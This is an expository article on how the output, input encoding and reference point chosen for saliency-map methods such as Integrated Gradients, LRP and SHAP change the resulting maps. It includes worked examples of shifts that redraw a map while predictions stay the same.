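# Manipulating saliency maps through the choice of reference point and input transformation

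## What is a saliency map, and what must be chosen before one can be computed?

A saliency map is a picture or list of scores, one for each feature of an input, showing how much that feature contributed to one prediction of a machine-learning model. A feature may be a pixel, a word or a table column. For an image classifier, the map is usually a heatmap, often with red for pixels that raised the predicted class's score and blue for pixels that lowered it. Developers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and people who must act on a prediction use them to judge whether to trust it. For example, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents maps intended for retina specialists, made for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs.

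The same prediction from the same model can yield several different saliency maps, because someone must first choose which output to explain, how to represent the input and what to compare the input with. Software often sets these choices by default, and people who view the map seldom see them. An analyst can therefore change the map, by accident or on purpose, without changing any of the model's predictions.

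### Outputs, gradients and attributions

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes a list of $N$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and returns one number, $f(x)$. A classifier returns a score for every class, so $f$ returns only the score for the class the analyst wants to explain. An attribution, $A_i$, is the score that a method gives to feature $i$, and "attribution" can also mean the process of computing these scores. The saliency map is the $N$ attributions arranged in the shape of the input.

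Many methods start from the gradient, the list of slopes $\partial f / \partial x_i$. Each slope measures how fast the output changes when feature $i$ alone changes by a tiny amount. The simplest map consists of the slopes themselves, often without their signs:

$$A_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

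These two formulas can rank the same features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments: $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so by gradient the second investment looks far more important. Suppose the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. The predicted capital is 115,000 dollars, and gradient times input attributes 105,000 of it to the first investment and 10,000 to the second. Both rankings are valid, since the investor can use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar and the products to see where the predicted capital comes from.

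The analyst gets a third answer by comparing this investor with a typical one who put in, for example, 95,000 and 200 dollars. The typical investor ends with 101,750 dollars, which is 13,250 less. The first investment accounts for 1.05 × 5,000 = 5,250 of this difference and the second for 10 × 800 = 8,000, so the second again contributes more. The typical investor is the reference point, the input with which the analyst compares the explained input. Papers also call it the baseline or the root point.

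### Methods with an explicit reference point

People assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause, and Sundararajan and colleagues use this to justify the reference point. But a neural network usually cannot accept an image with a pixel missing, so the analyst has to put some value in the pixel's place. That value is always one that a real pixel could have had, or at least one from the same range of numbers.

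Comparison with a reference point also repairs a defect of slopes. Consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the raw gradient and gradient times input both give the only feature no credit at all. Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slopes over the whole way from the reference point $x'$ to the input:

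$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The factor in front of the integral is the change in feature $i$ from the reference point to the input. The integral is the average slope along the straight line between them, with $\alpha$ running from 0 at the reference point to 1 at the input. With a reference point of 0, the slope in the example is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average slope is one half. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 times one half, or 1, which equals the full change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points.

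Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $S$ a subset of them, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and all others take their values from the reference point. Then

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

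The bracket is the change in the output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula is equivalent to switching the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, recording how much each switch changes the output, and averaging each feature's change over all orders.

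Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on this formula. They replace the single reference point with an expectation, so $v(S)$ becomes the expected output given only the features in $S$. If the features are independent, one can estimate it by filling in the absent features from a set of reference points, called background data, and averaging the outputs. For a linear model with weights $w_i$ and independent features, the result is $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average, the same calculation as with the typical investor above.

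Even with the same reference point, IG and Shapley values can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference point (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG follows the straight line between these points, along which $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it gives $x_1$ the whole output of 1. The Shapley formula gives each feature one half, because changing either feature alone leaves the minimum at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". They defend the straight line because, among methods that add up slopes along a single path, IG is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike.

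### Methods that pass the output backwards

Each neuron in a layered neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function such as ReLU. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which works backward through these layers. LRP treats the output score as the total "relevance" and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it, typically in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant from layer to layer, and the relevance that reaches the pixels forms the map. The paper defines LRP by such constraints and gives no single algorithm, so several rules can qualify and produce different maps.

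*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) derives rules of this kind by starting from a root point, an input at which the output is zero. For a building detector, this might be the same photograph with the building blurred out. Each pixel's score is the slope of the output with respect to that pixel at the root point, multiplied by the pixel's difference from its value there. A function has many root points, and Montavon and colleagues prefer one close to the original image. Searching for one is slow in a deep network and may fail, so they do a small decomposition at every neuron, each with its own root point, and pass the results down to the input.

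The permitted range of the inputs limits where these root points can lie, and so determines the rule. Pixels with a fixed minimum and maximum have a different rule from inputs that can take any value, and the formula for pixels includes those two limits. The explanation therefore depends directly on how the image is encoded.

### Completeness and implementation invariance

Researchers have proposed several properties that a good attribution method should have. Completeness requires that the attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the reference point:

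$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

IG and Shapley values satisfy completeness, but the raw gradient in general does not. In LRP, the attributions must sum to $f(x)$ itself. Completeness ensures that no part of the total is left unexplained, but it doesn't determine how the total is distributed across the map. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over all pixels or assigning all of it to the first pixel would give the correct total. The total also depends on the reference point. In the investment example, it was 115,000 dollars with zero as the reference and 13,250 dollars with the typical investor as the reference.

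Implementation invariance requires that models with equal outputs for all inputs get equal maps, however different they are inside. Methods that use only slopes of the whole function satisfy it automatically, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) counts SHAP among the methods that do so too. Against LRP, Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a counterexample from two small networks:

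$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The inner parts differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both networks output zero. At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1, and IG with a zero reference point attributes 1.5 to $x_1$ and −0.5 to $x_2$ in both. If each neuron divides its relevance only among its incoming values, LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ but 2 and −1 for $g$.

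In the variant of LRP that Ancona and colleagues analyse, a neuron's bias receives its own share of the relevance. On the same example, this variant gives 3 and −1 for both networks, so the discrepancy disappears. However, completeness no longer holds over the features, because their scores sum to 2 while the output is 1, with the remaining −1 assigned to the bias.

### The hidden reference point of zero

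Gradient times input also gives the scores 3 and −1, since the slopes at (3, 1) are 1 and −1. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP and gradient times input agree for every network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. At each neuron, LRP multiplies by the ratio of the function's output to its input, while the gradient computation multiplies by the function's slope. For ReLU, both numbers are 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not. The equality does not hold for other functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same identity for linear layers and notes that gradient times input has the practical benefit of needing no division, so no denominator can come too close to zero.

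Both formulas use an input of all zeros as their reference point, although neither shows it explicitly. Gradient times input multiplies the slope by $x_i$, which is the same as $x_i - 0$, the distance from zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states this as a theorem. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) identifies LRP as Deep Taylor Decomposition with a vector of zeros as the root point.

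One argument for using zero as the reference point is that a ReLU network without biases outputs exactly zero when all its inputs are zero. Ancona and colleagues observe that the output often stays near zero when there are biases, and they call the choice of zero "reasonable, although arbitrary".

### What has to be fixed

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sort the whole field by five choices: what the absence of a feature means, the reference, the path, the distribution of altered inputs on which a method tests the model, and the rule by which relevance passes through a network. Two more come before these, namely the output and the encoding. For the methods above, the list looks like this:

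| Choice | What it settles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Which number the attributions divide up | The score for "cat" or for "dog" |
| Encoding and scaling | Which numbers represent the input | Pixels from 0 to 1, or from −1 to 1 |
| Reference point or background data | What the input is compared with, and what fills in for absent features | A black image, zeros, a sample of the training data |
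| Path | How one gets from the reference point to the input | A straight line, or one feature at a time in every order |
| Propagation rule | How a neuron divides its relevance | With or without a share for the bias |

The choice of output matters even when the predicted class is not in doubt. LRP produces a separate map for each possible class, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, so a document has one map for the topic the classifier picked and others for the topics it rejected. Many classifiers also end in a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, so the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax before applying LRP.

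Encoding is the easiest choice to overlook because it looks like routine preparation. In their experiments on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Ancona and colleagues scaled the images so that the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1. Their zero reference point was therefore a uniform mid-grey. Kindermans and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 for one of their networks, which makes zero the black background. Gradient times input assigns zero to any pixel whose value is zero, so it blanks out the background on the 0 to 1 scale and the grey edges of the strokes on the −1 to 1 scale. Kindermans and colleagues hold that a map should not change when the encoding changes and the model compensates for it, a requirement they call input invariance.

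## How can shifting the input redraw the map while every prediction stays the same?

The simplest change of encoding is a constant shift, which adds the same vector $m$ to every input in the dataset. Analysts routinely do this, for example when they subtract the average from each column of a table. Changing a few of a neural network's constants can cancel the shift, so that every prediction stays exactly the same. Several widely used methods nevertheless produce different saliency maps after the change. Kindermans and colleagues at Google Brain and the Technical University of Berlin presented this result at a workshop in 2017 and published it as a book chapter in 2019.

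### How the first layer absorbs the shift

Take one neuron in the first layer of a network $f_1$. Before it applies ReLU or another simple function, it computes

$$z = w^\top x + b_1$$

Here $w$ is the neuron's list of weights, $w^\top x$ is the sum of each weight times its feature, and $b_1$ is the bias. Now suppose an analyst adds $m$ to every input. To compensate, the analyst copies the network and changes only the first-layer biases:

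$$b_2 = b_1 - w^\top m$$

When the copy, $f_2$, receives the shifted input, the same neuron computes

$$w^\top (x + m) + b_2 = w^\top x + w^\top m + b_1 - w^\top m = z$$

The two terms containing $m$ cancel. Each first-layer neuron needs its own correction because each has its own weights. All later layers then receive exactly the same numbers as before, so the output is unchanged. This holds for every input and every choice of $m$, and requires no retraining.

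The slopes also survive. Written as a function, the copy is $f_2(x') = f_1(x' - m)$, which is the graph of $f_1$ moved sideways. Moving a graph sideways changes where each slope occurs but not how steep it is, so the slope of $f_2$ at the shifted input equals the slope of $f_1$ at the original one:

$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_i}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The same formula also works for models without suitable biases, since a programmer can always add a step that subtracts $m$ before the input reaches the model. Convolutional networks, which slide small sets of weights called filters across an image, need such a step for most shifts. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) explain in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that a filter's bias in these networks is a single number repeated at every position. It can therefore cancel a shift only if the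 shift is the same at every pixel, and even then not near the edges if the network pads the image with zeros.

### Input invariance

Kindermans and colleagues reason that a shift which the biases cancel contributes nothing to the prediction, so it should contribute nothing to the explanation either. In general terms, input invariance requires a map to be as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is, and no more. For a constant shift, this means

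$$A_i(f_2,\, x + m) = A_i(f_1,\, x) \quad \text{for every feature } i$$

Input invariance is proposed as a second axiom because implementation invariance does not cover this case. As *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) points out, implementation invariance applies only to networks that agree globally. The networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ do not, because they generally return different outputs when given the same numbers. They agree only when each receives the data in its own encoding. A method can therefore satisfy implementation invariance and still fail input invariance, as gradient times input does.

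A saliency method can pass the input invariance test and still be useless, since one that returned the same picture for every input and every model would pass. Kindermans and colleagues therefore present input invariance as a prerequisite for reliable attribution, without claiming that it is enough.

The idea also applies to models that need no adjustment because their predictions already stay the same under some transformation. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) consider such models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*. One of their examples is a model that finds an abnormal heartbeat wherever it occurs in an electrocardiogram. If someone slides the signal along in time, the saliency map should slide with it.

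### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single neuron with weights $w = (2, 1)$ and bias $b = 0$. For the input $x = (1, 0)$, the output is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0 + 0 = 2$. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so gradient times input gives the map $(2, 0)$, which attributes the entire output to the first feature.

If we now shift every input by $m = (-1, -1)$, the input becomes $(0, -1)$ and the new bias is $0 - (2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot (-1)) = 3$. The output is $0 - 1 + 3$, which is still 2, and the slopes are still 2 and 1. But gradient times input now gives $(0, -1)$. The first feature gets no credit, and the second appears to have lowered the output.

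The general rule follows in one line. If $g_i$ is the slope for feature $i$, the new score is

$$(x_i + m_i)\, g_i = x_i g_i + m_i g_i$$

So each gradient-times-input score changes by the shift in that feature times its slope. The raw gradient does not multiply by the feature's value, so its map is $(2, 1)$ in both encodings. Gradient times input has a hidden reference point of zero, and the shift changes what that zero stands for, since 0 in the new encoding corresponds to 1 in the old one.

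In this example, the shift changes the Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) map even more, using the version of LRP that Kindermans and colleagues state, which gives no share to the bias. Before the shift, the products $w_i x_i$ are 2 and 0, and the map is $(2, 0)$. After the shift, the products are 0 and −1. The second feature now supplies the whole sum of −1, so it receives the whole relevance of 2, and the map becomes $(0, 2)$. Both maps add up to the correct output, so checking only the total would not reveal the change.

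### The share that goes to the biases

The gradient times input scores in the example add up to 2 before the shift and to −1 after it. Srinivas and Fleuret's work shows where the difference goes. They prove that the output of any ReLU network splits exactly into two sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The first sum is over the features and equals the total of the gradient times input map. The second is over all the biases in the network. The proof starts with a network without biases, where doubling the input doubles the output, so the output equals the sum of each feature times its slope. Biases are then added as weights on extra inputs.

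In the example, the split is 2 + 0 before the shift and −1 + 3 after it. In general, a constant shift adds $\sum_i m_i g_i$ to the first sum and subtracts the same amount from the second. These changes cancel, so the output cannot change, but a map that displays only the features shows only one of them.

The biases can account for a large part of the output even when nobody has tampered with them. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise the values passing through the network using stored averages. These averages act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that they are often much larger than the explicit biases. Srinivas and Fleuret propose attributing the output to the biases as well as the features. This accounts for the whole output in either encoding, but the split still depends on the encoding. In the example, the bias's share still rises from 0 to 3.

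### The test on handwritten digits

To test which methods satisfy input invariance, Kindermans and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each and was trained for ten passes through the data. They then built the second network by changing the first-layer biases to account for a shift of −1 at every pixel, so that it accepted values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues say they test a convolutional network, but they describe a multilayer perceptron, in which every neuron receives all the values from the layer below. The difference matters because each first-layer neuron in a perceptron has its own bias, so the biases can cancel any shift that is the same for every input, including one that contains a picture.

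Besides the raw gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (IG), the study tested several methods that need a brief introduction:

- Guided Backprop computes a gradient but modifies the rule for passing it back through ReLU neurons.
- PatternNet passes back patterns estimated from the data in place of the network's weights. Like Guided Backprop, it is meant to isolate the patterns in the input that activate neurons in higher layers.
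- PatternAttribution is a form of Deep Taylor Decomposition that derives its root point from the covariance of the data, that is, from how features and neuron outputs vary together.
- SmoothGrad makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, applies another method to all of them and averages the maps.

Kindermans and colleagues first compared the maps under the uniform shift of −1. They later repeated the comparison for methods that use a reference point with two patterned shifts, a checkerboard and a drawing of a cat. The results were as follows:

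| Method | Uniform shift of −1 | Checkerboard shift | Cat shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Same map | Not reported | Not reported |
| Guided Backprop | Same map | Not reported | Not reported |
| PatternNet | Same map | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gradient times input | Different map | Different map | Different map |
| IG, zero reference point | Different map | Different map | Different map |
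| IG, black reference point | Same map | Different map | Different map |
| Deep Taylor, zero root point (LRP) | Different map | Different map | Different map |
| Deep Taylor, PatternAttribution root point | Same map | Same map | Same map |
| SmoothGrad | Same result as the method it averages | Not reported | Not reported |

For the raw gradient, the missing entries leave no doubt about the answer, because the equality of slopes holds for every constant shift.

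Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so we can predict how the shift changes its digit maps. On the original scale, the black background is 0 and therefore scores 0. After the shift, the background is −1 and full ink is 0, so full-ink pixels score 0 and each background pixel scores the negative of its gradient. The solid parts of the digit disappear from the map, and their surroundings can appear.

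IG with a zero reference point fails for the same reason as gradient times input. A black reference point is an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the reference point shifts with the data and stays the same distance from it.

SmoothGrad neither causes nor fixes the problem. When it averages gradient times input over noisy copies of the input, every copy carries the same shift, so the average still contains $m_i$ times the average slope. The shift does not affect averages of raw gradients.

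Raw gradients, Guided Backprop and PatternNet pass partly because the two networks have identical weights. Kindermans and colleagues warn that all three would fail if the weights differed, even if the networks made identical predictions for every input. This is too pessimistic for the raw gradient, at least when both networks use the same encoding, because two functions that agree everywhere have the same gradient wherever it exists. But the warning applies to methods that use the weights in other ways, such as Guided Backprop.

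### Measuring the change instead of looking at it

Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps by eye and reported no numerical measure of how much they differed. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) criticised this in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* and used rank correlation instead, which equals 1 when two maps rank all the pixels in the same order. On MNIST, they obtained about 0.50 for raw gradients and 0.59 for SmoothGrad. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, raw gradients scored only 0.03. They thought this might be due to their network's low accuracy of 59%.

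These figures cannot come from the same test as the earlier result, which they seem to contradict. If the first-layer biases cancel the shift, the raw gradients are identical and their rank correlation is 1. Zhou and colleagues describe constant offsets in the data and the same network architecture, but no correction of the biases. Their scores may therefore include the effect of different weights or changed predictions. Two networks that start from different random weights can have quite different gradients even when they have learned the same task from the same data. Kindermans and colleagues avoided this problem by building the second network from the first. For the raw gradient and gradient times input, the result follows from the algebra, so there is no need to compare pictures.

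Developers can now run a version of the original test with Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. Its input invariance metric shifts the data, corrects the first-layer biases with the formula above, and checks whether the attributions have changed. The default shift is −1, as in the study. The metric accepts only a single number as the shift, so every feature changes by the same amount. With a black reference point, IG passed that kind of test but failed when the shift had a pattern.

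### A shift with a pattern

Kindermans and colleagues next set $m$ to an image of checkered boxes and added it to every digit. The biases again cancelled it, but the checkerboard now appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and IG with either the zero or the black reference point.

The black reference point stops working because it has the same value at every pixel. Suppose the checkerboard pattern adds 0.5 to some pixels and nothing to the others. The smallest value in the dataset is still 0, so the black image still consists of zeros. A background pixel inside one of the brighter boxes now has the value 0.5, so its IG score is 0.5 times the average slope along the path. Before the shift, it equaled its reference value and scored zero. An analyst who knew the pattern could add it to the reference point too, to restore the original map.

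PatternAttribution kept the same map because it relies on covariance, which depends only on how values vary around their averages. Adding the same pattern to every image changes the pixels' averages but not their covariance with anything else.

### Choosing the map first

The checkerboard appeared in the maps because it was in the data. Kindermans and colleagues then reversed the procedure: they chose the map they wanted and computed the shift that would produce it. Let $\hat{s}$ be the desired map for one particular input $x$. Under gradient times input, the shifted input must satisfy $(x_i + m_i)\, g_i = \hat{s}_i$ for every feature. Solving for the shift gives

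$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{g_i} - x_i$$

In the worked example, suppose someone wants the map $(0, 4)$ for the input $(1, 0)$. The formula gives $m_1 = 0/2 - 1 = -1$ and $m_2 = 4/1 - 0 = 4$. The shifted input is $(0, 4)$ and the new bias is $0 - (2 \cdot (-1) + 1 \cdot 4) = -2$. The output is $0 + 4 - 2 = 2$, as before, while gradient times input gives $(0, 4)$. The same method can produce any other pair of scores, because neither slope is zero.

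Redrawing the map this way is harder for an image classifier, because many pixels may have slopes close to zero. A pixel with a slope of 0.01 would need a value of 100 to get a score of 1, but ordinary pixel values lie between 0 and 1. If the slope is exactly zero, the score is zero whatever the pixel's value, so no shift can change it.

Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the desired map. They clipped the shift to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, replacing any larger value with 0.3 and any smaller one with −0.3. They explain that the map would otherwise have shown only the cat, and they wanted the digit to remain visible.

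With clipping, each score still moves toward its target, but by at most 0.3 times the size of the slope. If the same limits applied in the worked example, the shift would be $(-0.3, 0.3)$ and the bias 0.3. The output would remain 2, and the map would move from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.4, 0.3)$, far short of the intended $(0, 4)$. In the digit experiment, these partial movements were enough to make a cat visible in the explanation of a digit.

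The cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and IG with either reference point, even though the formula for the shift uses only gradient times input. Of the methods tested with this shift, only PatternAttribution resisted it.

### Could any complete map resist?

Methods that divide up the whole output failed more often than raw gradients, and one might suspect that completeness itself is to blame. Srinivas and Fleuret give a theoretical reason for the suspicion. They consider functions that consist of linear pieces, as the functions computed by ReLU networks do, and two properties that a map might have:

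- *Weak dependence* requires the map to stay the same throughout each region where the function is linear.
- *Completeness*, in the broad sense they use, requires that one can recover the output from the map and the input.

It has been proved that no map with one score per feature can, in general, have both properties. The problem is easiest to see in a linear model with $D$ features. The model has $D$ weights and one bias, and a map with $D$ scores can't hold all $D + 1$ numbers.

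The conflict appears in a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. At the inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4), the output responds three times as strongly to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. IG with a zero reference point gives the scores (2.5, 3.5) at the first input and (10, 6) at the second, so the ranking reverses although the slopes at the two inputs are the same. This happens because IG counts the slopes along the whole path from the reference point, and most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where $x_2$ matters more.

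Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the failures Kindermans and colleagues found may be unavoidable in the same way, and they describe input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence. The digit experiments do not support such a broad conclusion. PatternAttribution divides each neuron's relevance into shares that add up to the whole, so its scores account for the output, yet its maps stayed the same under every shift in the study. The theorem does not rule this out because the scores scale with the output and so vary within a linear region. Among complete maps, constant shifts therefore alter those whose reference point does not move with the data.

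### What someone would need to do it

The formula designs the shift $m$ for a single input, using that input's values and slopes, but the same $m$ then applies to the whole dataset. In the worked example, the shift $(-1, 4)$ adds $(-2, 4)$ to every gradient times input map. The input $(0, 1)$, for which the model predicts 1, would go from the map $(0, 1)$ to the map $(-2, 5)$, which nobody chose. In a deep network the slopes also differ from one input to the next, so the same shift adds a different pattern to each map. Kindermans and colleagues do not report how many other digits would have shown a recognisable cat. Someone could use the method as it stands to disguise one important decision, but it gives no general way to choose the maps for a whole dataset.

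The person would also need to control both the data preparation and the model's biases, or at least a step between them. Changing the input alone does not work. If the model in the example received the shifted input $(0, 4)$ with its old bias of 0, it would return 4 instead of 2, which could reveal the manipulation. Crabbé and van der Schaar describe a different attack, in which researchers search for tiny changes to an input that alter its map while keeping the prediction approximately the same. This attack does not change the model, but unlike the constant shift, it does not preserve the prediction exactly.

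The simpler failures can happen without anyone intending them. Two teams could deploy equivalent networks, one taking pixels from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and both could use gradient times input, which implicitly uses zero as its reference point. The teams would get the same predictions but different maps, even if neither had made a mistake in its code.

The cat manipulation is also limited because people can notice it. A shift of up to 0.3 on a scale of length 1 is visible in the image that the network receives, although a viewer who sees only the original photograph or scan would miss it. The map also looks wrong, since a cat makes no sense as the reason for reading a digit as a 3 or a 7. Kindermans and colleagues agree that a person looking at the map would catch the manipulation. They worry more about audio and language models, where people cannot easily judge by eye whether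 an attribution is plausible. The same would be true of a table with columns such as income and age, where a false map could give more weight to one column and less to another without looking out of place.

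## How much does the reference point alone change the map?

The constant shifts above changed the maps of Integrated Gradients (IG) because the data moved while the reference point stayed at zero. For IG, using zero as the reference on data shifted by $m$ gives the same map as using $-m$ on the original data. An analyst can therefore change the map without altering the data or the model by choosing another reference point, which in most software is a single setting.

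### One product, many maps

Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1) to show that two maps can disagree without either containing an error. The output is 1. The slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, and the slope for $x_2$ equals $x_1$.

With the reference (0, 0), both features rise together from 0 to 1. Each slope averages 0.5 along the way, so each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. With the reference (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets nothing. The second rises from 0 to 1 while its slope stays at 1, so it gets the whole output. The reference (0, 1) swaps the two attributions.

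| Reference point | Output there | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose $x_1$ is the mains supply, $x_2$ is a light switch, and the lamp is on when both are on. If the reference is (0, 0), we compare the lit lamp with a house where both are off. If it is (1, 0), we compare it with the same house just before someone pressed the switch. Most people who explain why the lamp came on have the second comparison in mind, so they name the switch.

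The three maps are not the only ones available. For a reference of the form $(c, 0)$, IG gives

$$A_1 = \frac{1 - c}{2}, \qquad A_2 = \frac{1 + c}{2}$$

Moving $c$ from 0 to 1 changes the map continuously from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and references of the form $(0, c)$ give the maps from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). An analyst can thus produce any split of the output into two nonnegative scores using reference values between 0 and 1. With $c = 2$, the map is (−0.5, 1.5), and the first feature appears to have lowered the output. All these maps satisfy completeness, and the model's output is zero at all these reference points, so neither fact helps to choose among them.

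### A feature that equals its reference gets zero

Because IG multiplies each average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, a feature that equals its reference value scores zero, however steep the slope. Shapley values computed with a single reference point behave the same way, because switching a feature from its reference value to an identical actual value doesn't change the model's output. Sarpong and Commey list this property among the field's axioms as "missingness".

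Giving no credit to a feature that matches its reference value is reasonable in a comparison, since a feature that did not change cannot explain a difference. But the value used to represent "missing" is usually also one that a feature can have. With a black reference image, black pixels cannot get any credit, even when they make up the object that the model recognised.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed how the reference colour affects the map for Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black reference, the map for a killer whale left out the black parts of the animal. With a reference of another colour, the map left out the pixels of that colour instead.

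Their example from medicine is a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements including blood sugar. The model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. Yet IG with a reference of all zeros would attribute none of the predicted risk to a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. The same reference distorts healthy patients' maps by comparing their normal level with a fatal one, so blood sugar can appear to have greatly lowered their risk. A typical healthy level would be a more sensible reference, but choosing it takes medical knowledge that the formula does not contain.

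### Reference points for images

When Sundararajan and colleagues introduced IG in 2017, they advised choosing a reference point where the model's output is near zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. They added that the reference should contain no signal. A near-zero output isn't enough, because someone can make tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" is zero. With that photograph as the reference, the map would reflect its contents as well as those of the explained image. The researchers noted that a black image and an image of random noise both show no objects, but recommended black because it may give cleaner pictures of edges.

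Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternative reference points, building on earlier papers on how to represent missing pixels. The table below adds white and average-colour references to the ones they discussed.

| Reference image | What "missing" means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No light | No credit for black pixels |
| White | Full brightness | No credit for white pixels |
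| Average colour | A typical value | No credit for pixels of that colour |
| Farthest possible image | The opposite extreme for each pixel | Contains much information about the original |
| Blurred copy | No fine detail | Little credit for smooth areas |
| Uniform noise | Any value, all equally likely | Chance matches leave specks in the map |
| Original plus Gaussian noise | The same value, imprecisely known | Chance matches leave specks in the map |
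| Sample of real images | Whatever other images have there | Needs many samples, and someone must choose them |

Sturmfels and colleagues designed the farthest possible image to remove the blind spot. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this reference image has a 0 wherever the original value is above one half and a 1 wherever it is below, so every pixel differs from its reference by at least half the range. But the result is a high-contrast negative of the photograph in which the object's outline can remain visible, so a map computed from it no longer compares the image with an absence of information.

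A blurred copy looks more like an image with its information removed. Each blurred pixel is a weighted average of the original pixel and its neighbours. In a clear sky or a plain wall, that average is almost the same as the original, so these areas get little credit, while edges and textures get more.

To use a whole sample of reference images, an analyst computes an IG map for each and averages the maps. This method is called Expected Gradients:

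$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

Here $D$ is the distribution the references come from, often the training data. A black pixel can now receive credit, because most of the sampled images have another colour there. However, the analyst still has to choose $D$. In the product example, averaging the maps for (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives (0.25, 0.75), while averaging all three maps in the table gives (0.5, 0.5). The choice of background data for SHAP raises the same difficulty. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) also reports that Expected Gradients often gives too much importance to irrelevant background.

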